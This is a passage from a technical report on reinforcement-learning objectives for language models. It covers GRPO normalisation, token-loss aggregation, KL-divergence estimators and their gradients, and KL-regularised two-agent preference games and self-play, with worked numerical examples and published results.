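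Plain REINFORCE weights each response by its reward R, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of R · ∇log π(y|x) over responses sampled from π is the sum of ∇π(y|x) over the right answers. This sum is ∇p, where p is the probability of a right answer, so the objective is h(p) = p.

Rejection sampling discards the wrong answers and averages ∇log π over the right ones. Restricting the average to right answers divides it by their total probability p, so the expected update is ∇p / p, the gradient of log p. This is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a set number of right answers. If it instead draws M responses and skips the prompt when all are wrong, the expected update is multiplied by the probability of finding at least one right answer.

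GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not change the average gradient. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the policy answers correctly with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). For large groups, the expected update is therefore ∇p / √(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin √p.

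The table gives the increase in h when p rises by one percentage point.

| Algorithm | h(p) | From 0.10 to 0.11 | From 0.50 to 0.51 | From 0.90 to 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GRPO | 2·arcsin √p | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Under rejection sampling, the gain on the hard prompt counts almost nine times as much as the same gain on the easy one. Under GRPO, the two gains count about equally, but each counts more than the same gain on a prompt the policy gets right half the time. These differences matter when prompts compete for the model's capacity. An update that raised p from 0.10 to 0.11 on the hard prompt and lowered it from 0.90 to 0.85 on the easy one would raise the average of log p but lower the averages of p and of 2·arcsin √p.

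Small groups weaken the effect. With eight responses and p = 0.1, all eight are wrong 43% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing. For these values, Davis and Recht's finite-group formula gives a factor of 2.33 on ∇p, compared with 3.33 from the large-group formula. With eight responses and p = 0.5, the factors are 1.86 and 2 respectively.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. They point out that with a single prompt every increasing h defines the same problem, and that a sufficiently flexible policy would reach p = 1 on every prompt whichever h it maximised. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, which scale errors differently but usually give similar results.

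Their argument assumes that there is no KL penalty. With one, h changes the optimum even for a single prompt. The cheapest way to raise p is to scale up all the right answers by the same factor, and the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to p is then logit p − logit p_ref, where logit p = log( p/(1−p) ) and p_ref is the reference policy's chance of a right answer. Setting the derivative of h(p) − β·KL to zero gives

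logit p = logit p_ref + h′(p)/β.

With p_ref = 0.1 and β = 0.5, REINFORCE has its optimum at p = 0.45, which agrees with the closed-form solution in the first section. The optimum is 0.68 for rejection sampling and 0.93 for GRPO with groups of eight. GRPO divides the reward by a standard deviation below 1, which makes the reward larger relative to the penalty, much as a smaller β would. This calculation assumes that the penalty is outside the advantage, as in the GRPO formula. If the program subtracts the penalty from the reward before standardising, it divides both by the same number, so the penalty's weight relative to the reward is still β.

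Liu, Liu and colleagues studied the effect of dividing by the standard deviation when training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. On easy problems the rewards soon became nearly identical, so their standard deviation fell towards zero. Dividing by it then produced very large gradients and unstable training, and leaving out the division helped. On hard problems the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. They recommend subtracting the mean of the group but dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch. In their tests on base models, this gave higher accuracy than dividing by the group's own standard deviation. The batch's standard deviation is the same for every prompt in the batch, so using it also brings h back close to p, up to a scale factor.

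### Averaging over tokens

A program must also combine token losses from responses of different lengths. Lambert describes three rules. Sequence-mean, which GRPO uses, averages the token losses within each response and then averages the results across responses. Token-mean divides the sum of all token losses by the total number of tokens. Fixed-length normalisation divides the same sum by a constant, such as the maximum length L times the number of responses.

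For a group with one response of 10 tokens and one of 100, and with L = 100, the weights are as follows.

| Rule | One token of the short response | One token of the long response | Whole short response | Whole long response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-mean | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Token-mean | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Fixed-length | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Since log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, every token should have the same weight, and a long response should contribute more terms. Sequence-mean instead gives every response the same total weight, so each token in a long response counts for less. Fixed-length normalisation gives the gradient of the summed loss multiplied by a constant. Token-mean gives a gradient in the same direction within a batch, but takes smaller steps when the batch contains long responses. If the program applies token-mean to each prompt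 separately, prompts with long responses also lose weight relative to the others.

Sequence-mean changes the objective. Its expected update is the average of (A/T) · ∇log π(y|x), so the policy climbs the average advantage *per token*. Suppose that half the answers to a prompt are right and that the advantage is the reward minus 0.5. The four kinds of response then have these values:

| Response | Advantage | Advantage per token |
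|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 tokens | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.5 | +0.005 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.5 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 10 tokens | −0.5 | −0.05 |

The policy gains most from short correct answers and loses least from long wrong ones, so training pushes it to shorten correct answers and lengthen wrong ones. Dividing by the response length T also makes the baseline b favour longer responses. Subtracting b from every reward would leave the average gradient unchanged, but subtracting b/T penalises short responses more than long ones.

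*DAPO* (2025) introduces a GRPO variant of the same name that uses token-mean instead of sequence-mean, and gives two practical reasons for the change. Under sequence-mean, a model learns too little from good long reasoning, and training does too little to discourage long responses full of gibberish and repetition, so response length and randomness grow in an unhealthy way. Both reasons follow from the table. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by response length. *ERPO* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO's rule as fixed-length, while *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups it with token-mean. Within a single batch, the fixed-length and token-mean rules differ only by a constant factor.

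Huang and colleagues argue that token-mean is also biased. If wrong answers are longer than right ones, their extra tokens give them more weight in the loss. In the group above, if the short response is right and the long one is wrong, the wrong answer has 91% of the weight. Their remedy, balanced aggregation, takes one token-mean over the right answers and another over the wrong ones, then combines the two in proportion to the number of responses in each set.

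The exact policy gradient has this imbalance too, so it is not a bias in the statistical sense. As evidence of a bias, Huang and colleagues cite the token-mean loss, which drifted far above zero during training while the other two losses stayed near it. But when ρ is close to 1, the loss is minus the average advantage per token, so it is positive whenever wrong answers are longer. The drift confirms that the lengths differed but provides little information about the gradient. Balanced aggregation could still be the better rule in practice if keeping the two sides level makes training steadier.

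They tested the three rules with 16 responses per prompt for 500 steps, on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The figures are average percentage accuracies on six benchmarks, at the best point of training and at the end.

| Model and training data | Sequence-mean | Token-mean | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 / 34.5 | 36.0 / 33.6 | 36.3 / 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 / 44.8 | 48.8 / 43.6 | 49.3 / 47.0 |
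| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 / 31.7 | 35.4 / 32.9 | 34.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 / 46.1 | 48.4 / 43.5 | 48.8 / 46.4 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that token-mean suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sequence-mean suits Qwen3-1.7B. They attribute this to response lengths, which varied more for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but differed more between right and wrong answers for Qwen3-1.7B. The results fit this explanation only loosely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B finished with higher accuracy under sequence-mean on DAPO-17k, and Qwen3-1.7B peaked slightly higher under token-mean on Polaris. Balanced aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and the best peak in two. Most of the differences are around a point, and the averages have no error bars.

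Other comparisons also give mixed results. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base converged faster and reached higher accuracy with token-mean, especially on hard problems. For the post-trained Qwen3-8B, sequence-mean did better on most datasets. They suggest that such a model already reasons stably, so equalising token weights is unnecessary or even harmful, but they do not test this explanation separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026), which works outside the usual token-by-token setting, reports slightly better results and fewer loss spikes with token-mean.

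*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. It starts from group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that replaces the token ratios ρ with one ratio for the whole response, ( π(y|x) / π_old(y|x) )^(1/T). Differentiating this ratio gives a factor of 1/T, so GSPO has the same length bias as sequence-mean. The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by T to cancel this factor.

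| Model | Measure | GSPO | LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Average response length (tokens) | 2,611 | 3,940 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Accuracy on AIME 2025 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Average response length (tokens) | 6,757 | 11,014 |

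The correction lengthens responses, and on these tasks longer responses are more accurate. But the factor 1/T may not be the only reason GSPO's responses were short. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct under matched conditions, its responses grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO, although both methods divide by length. They argue that the effects of right and wrong answers on length roughly cancel in GRPO, whereas GSPO's clipping removes more of the wrong answers and leaves the push towards short right answers unopposed. On six multimodal benchmarks, the model averaged 44.0 with GRPO, 43.6 with GSPO and 45.6 with LUSPO.

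No single rule works best for every model in the experiments. The derivation shows that fixed-length normalisation follows the stated objective, token-mean nearly follows it, and sequence-mean does not. A rule that departs from the objective may still train a particular model better over a few hundred steps, particularly if it keeps the updates steady. Lambert notes that developers often choose whichever rule is most numerically stable or gives the least noisy loss.

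### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Programs estimate the KL divergence from the responses they sample. For a response drawn from π, let w = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x). The three common estimators, often called k1, k2 and k3, are

k1 = −log w

k2 = ½ · (log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, though individual values can be negative. The average of w is the sum of π_ref over all responses, which is 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. Individual values of k3 are never negative. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence, and the approximation is best when the policies are close.

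Developers often choose k3 because it is usually less noisy than k1, but this is not guaranteed. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the divergence between a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews and the model before tuning. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. k3 varied more because negative reviews were common before tuning and very rare afterwards, so w was enormous when the tuned model produced one. For some prompts the variance of k3 can be unbounded, and numerical errors in computing w pulled its average below the true value.

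Amini and colleagues recommend a different estimator, which computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adds up the results. The estimator is unbiased by the chain rule, and its variance is never greater than that of k1. In the GPT-2 test, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. They also trained 18 models with each estimator at various values of β, and 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and divergence were trained with the new estimator.

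### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence does not always lead to an accurate gradient. The parameters affect the average of k in two ways: they change the value of k for each response, and they change how often the policy produces that response. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

∇KL = E( ∇k ) + E( k · ∇log π(y|x) ).

If a program adds k to the loss and uses automatic differentiation, it computes only the first part of the gradient, because it treats the sampled responses as fixed data. If it instead subtracts β·k from the reward and treats k as a constant, it computes only the second part.

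For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π(y|x), which is zero. Adding k1 to the loss therefore applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. The second part is then the whole gradient, so it is correct to put k1 in the reward, which gives the modified reward R(x,y) of the first section.

Tang and Munos (2025) work out the other cases in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The derivative of k2 is k1 · ∇log π, so k2 gives the right gradient when added to the loss, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. The derivative of k3 is (1 − w) · ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), the divergence in the opposite direction. GRPO adds k3 to the loss, so it penalises a different quantity from the one in the objective.

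In the two-response example, the reference gives each response probability 0.5, and the policy now gives the better one 0.88. The last two columns show the gradient of the estimated penalty with respect to the log-odds of the better response. A positive gradient means that training pulls the policy back towards the reference. The true gradient is 0.21.

| Estimator | Value on the better response | Value on the worse response | Average | Gradient from the loss | Gradient from the reward |
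|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.57 | −1.43 | 0.328 | 0 | 0.21 |
| k2 | 0.16 | 1.03 | 0.264 | 0.21 | −0.09 |
| k3 | 0.13 | 1.76 | 0.328 | 0.38 | −0.17 |

When k3 is in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy now produces the worse response less often than the reference does, so a correct penalty should make that response more likely. Subtracting k1 does this because k1 is negative for that response, so subtracting it raises the reward. But k3 is large and positive for the same response, so subtracting it discourages the response further.

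Adding k3 to the loss at least pulls in the right direction, but it leads to a different optimum. Tang and Munos give the solution for a penalty on KL(π_ref, π) as

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / ( λ − r(x,y) ),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the better response has probability 0.81 under this formula and 0.88 under the intended one. With β = 0.1 the figures are 0.95 and 0.99995. The reversed penalty makes it costly to abandon anything the reference often produces, so the worse response keeps a probability of almost 5%. Results that rely on the exponential formula, including the equilibria of penalised games, do not describe a policy trained this way.

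### Penalties on single tokens

Programs usually apply the estimators to each token and add up the results. For the value of the KL divergence this is correct, by the chain rule. For its gradient it can leave something out, since a token also determines which states the policy visits later. Tang and Munos write the full gradient as

∇KL = E Σ_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t) · Σ_{u≥t} log( π(y_u|s_u) / π_ref(y_u|s_u) ).

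Each token's log-probability is weighted by the sum of the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. A loss that differentiates each token's divergence separately keeps only the token's own log-ratio, so it gives only part of the gradient, even if it uses k2.

In the two-token example of the previous section, the optimal policy writes A first with probability 0.81. Its divergence from the reference on the second token is 0.328 nats after A and zero after B, so choosing A adds a later penalty to the immediate one. The full gradient of the divergence with respect to the log-odds of A is 0.274, of which 0.223 comes from the first token and 0.051 from the second. A per-token loss omits the 0.051. If the probability of writing C after A stays at 0.88, the probability of A rises to 0.85 under the partial penalty. Putting k1 in the reward avoids this error if each token's penalty also counts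 against the tokens before it.

The size of these errors depends on how far the policy moves from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and using k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as the correct per-token gradient. The policy stayed close to the reference, where KL(π, π_ref) and KL(π_ref, π) are nearly equal. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising only the divergence. These two models started far apart, and the k3 loss reduced the divergence only slightly. The correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily, and the full gradient over whole responses reduced it faster.

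### Experiments on where to put the penalty

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, and the best accuracy of the four |
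| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at most for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | That of the reversed divergence, token by token | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

The theory predicts most of this. When training with k1 in the loss remained stable, accuracy was close to that of a run with no penalty, as expected for a term that averages to zero. The other runs with k1 in the loss were probably unstable because the term adds noise.

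At β = 0.05, Qwen trained with k1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests than Qwen trained with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the gain was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%). Shah and colleagues also tested each estimator in both the reward and the loss with Qwen, which restores the full gradient. Both versions beat k3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

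Comparing the methods at the same β leaves some doubt about what caused the gap in accuracy, because k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward penalise different quantities, and one penalty may have been stronger. Accuracy fell as β rose for both methods, so a stronger penalty alone would lower it. Shah and colleagues measured the divergence from the reference and the randomness of the two policies, and report that neither explains the gap.

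They also found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs best without a KL term. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where responses come from a version of the policy that is several updates old. On an arithmetic puzzle, with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates, training was unstable without a penalty. With β = 0.005, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable. None of the four placements gives an exact gradient when the responses are out of date, so this result is evidence that the penalty stabilises training, not that it faithfully implements the objective.

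### Which recipes keep the penalty

Early RLHF systems put k1 in the reward. GRPO moved the penalty into the loss and switched to k3. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 reasoning model that made GRPO widely known, did the same. Tang and Munos found similar losses in popular open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct, so a developer who uses such a library may be training with the reversed divergence without having chosen it.

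Other recipes use a very small β or no penalty. *DAPO* drops the KL term so that the policy can move far from its starting point, which also saves the memory needed for a reference model. The training library Prime-RL has removed its KL loss, and the 2026 objectives of Huang and colleagues and of Liu, Yin and colleagues have no KL term. All of these train on problems with checkable answers, where over-optimisation is less of a risk.

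Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves between resets, but no longer ties it to the original model.

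## How the objective is written for two agents

When two models train together, the score of one can depend on what the other writes. Each still has an objective of the familiar form, a payoff minus a KL penalty. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, state it for any number of players. For two players it is

J_i(π1, π2) = E_x ( E u_i(x, y1, y2) − β_i · KL(π_i, π_ref,i) ), for i = 1 and 2.

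Here y1 and y2 are responses drawn from π1 and π2, and u_i is agent i's payoff, which may come from a reward model, a preference model or a checker. Chen and Zhang use the same KL coefficient for every agent, but separate coefficients let a developer hold one agent closer to its reference policy than the other.

If π2 is fixed, agent 1 faces the single-model problem of the first section. Its reward for a response is ū_1(x,y1), the response's average payoff over agent 2's responses under π2, so its best response is π_ref,1 · exp(ū_1/β_1) / Z. Agent 2's best response has the same form, and a pair of policies that satisfies both formulas is a Nash equilibrium. Each formula contains the other agent's policy, so the two must be solved together, as the next section describes. When the references are uniform, game theorists call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose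 better options more often, but not always.

### Payoffs and the order of moves

The agents' payoffs are opposed if u_1 + u_2 is constant, as when a judge compares the agents' answers and one agent's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing. They are shared if u_1 = u_2, as when the agents write parts of one program and a test suite scores the whole. All other payoffs are mixed.

Two agents can have opposed payoffs without competing on response quality. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, train one model to write responses that are easy to judge and another to write alternatives that are hard to compare with them. The payoff is the amount of disagreement among five preference models, which the first model minimises and the second maximises. The aim is to find comparisons that the preference models are likely to get wrong.

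The agents can also move simultaneously or in turn. If they move simultaneously, neither reads the other's response, even if one finishes first. If they move in turn, the first agent is called the leader and the second the follower. The follower reads the leader's response y1, so its policy is π2(y2 | x, y1).

| Payoffs | At once | One after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | A judge compares two independent answers | The follower tries to beat an answer it has read |
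| Shared | Two independent contributions receive one score | The follower revises a draft, and both receive the score of the result |
| Mixed | Two assistants serve different users but share a budget | One agent sets a task and the other tries to solve it |

The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) sorts methods in a similar way and places CORY, which trains partners in turn, among the cooperative ones. Descriptions of ordinary RLHF use the same vocabulary, but there is less agreement about who leads. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer who picks the reward model and β as the leader and the policy optimiser as the follower. The survey describes the STA-RLHF method, in which the language model leads and the reward model follows. In the two-agent formulations covered in this report, both agents are language models.

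The order of moves can change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three responses and three groups of people. Suppose 40% rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, so each response loses to one of the others. With no KL penalty and simultaneous moves, both agents choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each agent wins half the time. If they move in turn, the follower sees the leader's response and can always pick the one that beats it. The leader does best by always choosing A, which wins 40% of the time, compared with 35% for B and 25% for C.

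Pásztor and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, both for simultaneous play and for taking turns, with a preference model as judge. The leader's answers were about as good as those of the policy trained for simultaneous play, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower's revisions beat the leader's answers 60.5% of the time.

### Two meanings of "optimised jointly"

Optimising two agents "jointly" can mean either maximising a single number, such as J_1 + J_2, over both policies, or having each agent maximise its own objective, with the pair settling at an equilibrium. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, use the first meaning for cooperating language models, whose common objective is the expected sum of all agents' rewards. They add that settings which mix cooperation and competition may call for an equilibrium instead.

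Maximising each agent's own objective and maximising the sum of the two can lead to opposite behaviour. Suppose two agents write adjacent parts of a report, and each can write plainly or pad its text. Padding raises an agent's own score by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Each reference policy pads half the time, and β = 0.5. An agent maximising its own objective counts only the gain of 1 from padding, so at equilibrium each pads with probability 0.88 and has an objective of −1.04. Padding changes the total score by 1 − 2 = −1, so maximising the sum gives a padding probability of 0.12 and an objective of −0.28 for each agent. Both agents are better off, but this is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its own objective by padding more.

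### Opposite signs in the preference objective

The best-known two-agent objective for language models comes from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They replace the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and outputs P(y ≻ y'), which allows cycles like the one above. P(π ≻ π') is the average of this probability over prompts and over responses from the two policies. With a KL penalty it becomes

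P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π, π_ref) + β · KL(π', π_ref).

One player chooses π to maximize the objective, and the other chooses π' to minimize it. The KL term for π' has a plus sign because any divergence of π' from the reference then raises the objective, which penalizes the minimizing player.

Because the two KL terms have opposite signs, swapping the players gives P_β(π' ≻ π) = 1 − P_β(π ≻ π'). The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and a single function describes it. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same objective and shows that both players have the same policy at the equilibrium. It calls the maximising player the main agent and the other the enhancer, because the enhancer helps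 the main agent learn.

Ye and colleagues also point out what happens if the payoff is the log-odds of winning, log( P / (1 − P) ), instead of the probability. When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal r(x,y) − r(x,y'), and the objective splits into two parts:

( E r(x,y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) ) − ( E r(x,y') − β · KL(π', π_ref) ).

With log-odds as the payoff, neither player's choice affects the other's part of the objective, so each solves the ordinary RLHF problem. With the preference probability as the payoff, the equilibrium is different even for Bradley–Terry preferences. In the first section's example, with rewards 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, the log-odds payoff gives the better response a probability of 0.88. Under the probability payoff, the better response wins 73% of the time against the worse one and 50% against itself. Its payoff is therefore 0.231 higher than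 the worse response's, whatever the opponent does, and its equilibrium probability is only 0.61. The same β acts as a much stronger penalty when the payoff lies between 0 and 1.

### When each agent pays only its own penalty

The general form at the start of this section charges each agent only for its own divergence. The preference objective also credits each agent with the opponent's. For agent 1 the two versions are

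own penalty: P(π1 ≻ π2) − β · KL(π1, π_ref)

opposite signs: P(π1 ≻ π2) − β · KL(π1, π_ref) + β · KL(π2, π_ref).

If the agents answer a prompt independently, KL(π2, π_ref) does not depend on π1. With π2 fixed, including this term only adds a constant to agent 1's objective, which does not change which policy maximises it. The same holds for agent 2, so both versions have the same best responses, equilibria and gradients for each agent. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (2022) contains a general form of this result, in which the solution of a min-max problem with opposite-sign penalties is the equilibrium at which each player responds under its own penalty. Papers use either version. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) notes that most earlier work on entropy penalties, which are KL penalties with a uniform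 reference, includes only the player's own term.

The derivation fails if one agent (the follower) reads text written by the other (the leader). The follower's divergence is then an average over the leader's responses, so the leader can change it.

Suppose the leader can open with A or B, and its reference gives each probability 0.5. After A, the follower chooses between two replies that give it payoffs of 1 and 0. After B, both replies give it 0.881. The leader receives 1 minus the follower's payoff, the follower's reference is uniform, and β = 0.5 for both agents. After A, the follower picks the better reply with probability 0.881, at a divergence of 0.328 nats from its reference. After B, it stays at the reference. The leader's expected payoff is 0.119 either way, so if its objective includes only its own penalty, it opens with A half the time. If the two penalties enter its objective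 with opposite signs, the leader also receives 0.5 · 0.328 = 0.164 for opening with A, and its optimal probability of A rises to 0.58. It then prefers openings that draw the follower away from the follower's reference, even though they don't improve the leader's own payoff.

Formenti and colleagues derive the general solution for opposite signs. The leader's policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(−V_F/β_L), where β_L is the leader's coefficient and V_F is the most the follower can obtain after its own penalty is subtracted. In the example, V_F is 0.717 after A and 0.881 after B. If each agent's objective included only its own penalty, the follower's payoff would replace V_F. With equal coefficients, this changes the leader's log-odds between two openings by the difference in the follower's divergence, in nats. For long responses, that difference can be several nats or more, enough to outweigh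 a modest difference in payoff.

The distinction is easy to miss in games with many steps. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a value function with opposite-sign penalties at every step. The paper says that minimising this function is equivalent to player 2 maximising its own reward minus its own divergence. This is true for the choice at a single step if later values are fixed. It generally isn't true over a whole game, because player 2's actions affect which states player 1 reaches, and the value function counts player 1's divergence in those states in player 2's favour. The paper's results are still valid because they concern the equilibrium of the value function, but they describe the opposite-sign game.

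Either version can be used for a shared conversation. Giving the two KL terms opposite signs keeps the game constant-sum, so the theory for such games still applies, but it also gives each agent a reason to push the other away from its reference policy. Penalizing each agent only for its own divergence removes that incentive, but the theorems for constant-sum games no longer apply.

### What the average over two agents measures

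Since the single-model objective is an average over prompts, it may seem natural to average over agents too, and to train or monitor the pair with one number. For opposed payoffs this does not work. Under opposite signs, the two objectives add up to 1, so their mean is

(J_1 + J_2) / 2 = 1/2

for every pair of policies. Its gradient is zero everywhere. If each agent pays only its own penalty, the chances of winning still add up to 1 but the penalties no longer cancel:

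(J_1 + J_2) / 2 = 1/2 − (β/2) · ( KL(π1, π_ref) + KL(π2, π_ref) ).

This expression no longer contains the preferences. Its maximum is 1/2, reached only when both agents are identical to the reference, so maximising it would undo all training. It is also a misleading measure of progress, because it falls as the agents learn. The figures below are for the earlier example, with rewards 1 and 0 and probabilities as payoffs.

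| Quantity | Both agents at the reference | Both agents at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the better response | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Mean objective, opposite signs | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mean objective, own penalties | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Win rate against the reference | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| Duality gap | 0.026 | 0 |

The metrics in the last two rows do reflect the improvement. The win rate against a fixed opponent is easy to estimate, but it is weak evidence of how the policy would do against other opponents. The duality gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to its best response while the other keeps its policy fixed. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) uses it because it is never negative and is zero only at the equilibrium. For agents that answer independently, the gap is the same under both sign conventions, because an agent's possible gain does not depend on terms it cannot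 change. However, measuring the gap requires a best response, which for a language model means another training run.

### Why self-play still learns

In self-play, a single model with parameters θ supplies both responses. Both policies are therefore π_θ, and P_β(π_θ ≻ π_θ) is 1/2 for every θ. Self-play still improves the model. In Munos and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a larger language model preferred the self-play model's summaries to the supervised model's 98.3% of the time.

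*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes the objective as J(θ; μ), where μ is the competitor. Each update sets μ to the current policy and then holds it fixed, so the gradient includes only the effect of θ on the model's own side of the comparison. In the example with two responses, raising the log-odds of the better one, starting from the reference, gains 0.058 per unit on the model's own side and loses the same amount because the opponent also gets stronger. Differentiating both sides would therefore give zero, but with the opponent fixed the gradient is 0.058, and the update makes the better response more likely.

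Munos and colleagues' policy gradient has this form. For a response y from the model and y' from the opponent, it is the average of

∇log π(y|x) · ( P(y ≻ y'|x) − 1/2 − β · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) ).

The objective contains only the model's own KL term, because the opponent's term has no gradient when the opponent is fixed. The 1/2 is a baseline.

A program can also train on both responses by weighting y by P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 and y' by P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2, each minus its own KL term, then averaging the two gradients. This is a valid self-play update because each gradient is computed as if the other response came from a fixed opponent. Averaging the payoffs first and giving both responses the result would remove the preference signal, because the two preference terms cancel for every pair.

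Self-play can also arise without an explicit game. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) fits a policy directly to comparisons, as DPO does. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that if the compared responses come from the current policy, the expected IPO gradient is identical to the self-play update in the regularised preference game. This result also relies on treating the sampling policy as fixed when differentiating the loss.

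### Shared payoffs and the potential function

When both agents receive the same payoff u and move at once, a single number does describe the whole game, but it is not the mean of the two objectives. Define

Φ(π1, π2) = E u − β_1 · KL(π1, π_ref,1) − β_2 · KL(π2, π_ref,2).

If agent 1 changes its policy while agent 2 keeps its own, agent 2's penalty stays the same, so Φ changes by the same amount as J_1. Likewise, Φ changes by the same amount as J_2 when only agent 2 changes its policy. Game theorists call such a function a potential. At a joint maximum of Φ, neither agent can raise Φ alone, so neither can raise its own objective, and the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

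This derivation adapts a known result. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) notes that a game with a potential still has one when each player receives its own entropy bonus. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covers KL penalties and games in which a potential tracks each player's gains only to within an error α. In these games, if a pair of policies has a potential within ε of the maximum, neither player can gain more than ε + 2α by changing its policy alone, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium.

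The mean of J_1 and J_2 differs from Φ because both agents receive the full payoff but each pays only one penalty. With equal coefficients,

(J_1 + J_2) / 2 = E u − (β/2) · ( KL(π1, π_ref,1) + KL(π2, π_ref,2) ),

so maximising the mean has the same effect as halving β. Suppose that two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they choose A, 0.5 if they choose B, and nothing if they differ. The references are uniform. With β = 0.5, the only equilibrium gives A a probability of 0.80. Maximising the mean gives 0.98, at which point either agent could raise its own objective by returning to 0.87.

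Not every equilibrium maximises the potential. With β = 0.1, the same game has three:

| Probability of A, each agent | Expected payoff | KL, each agent (nats) | Potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
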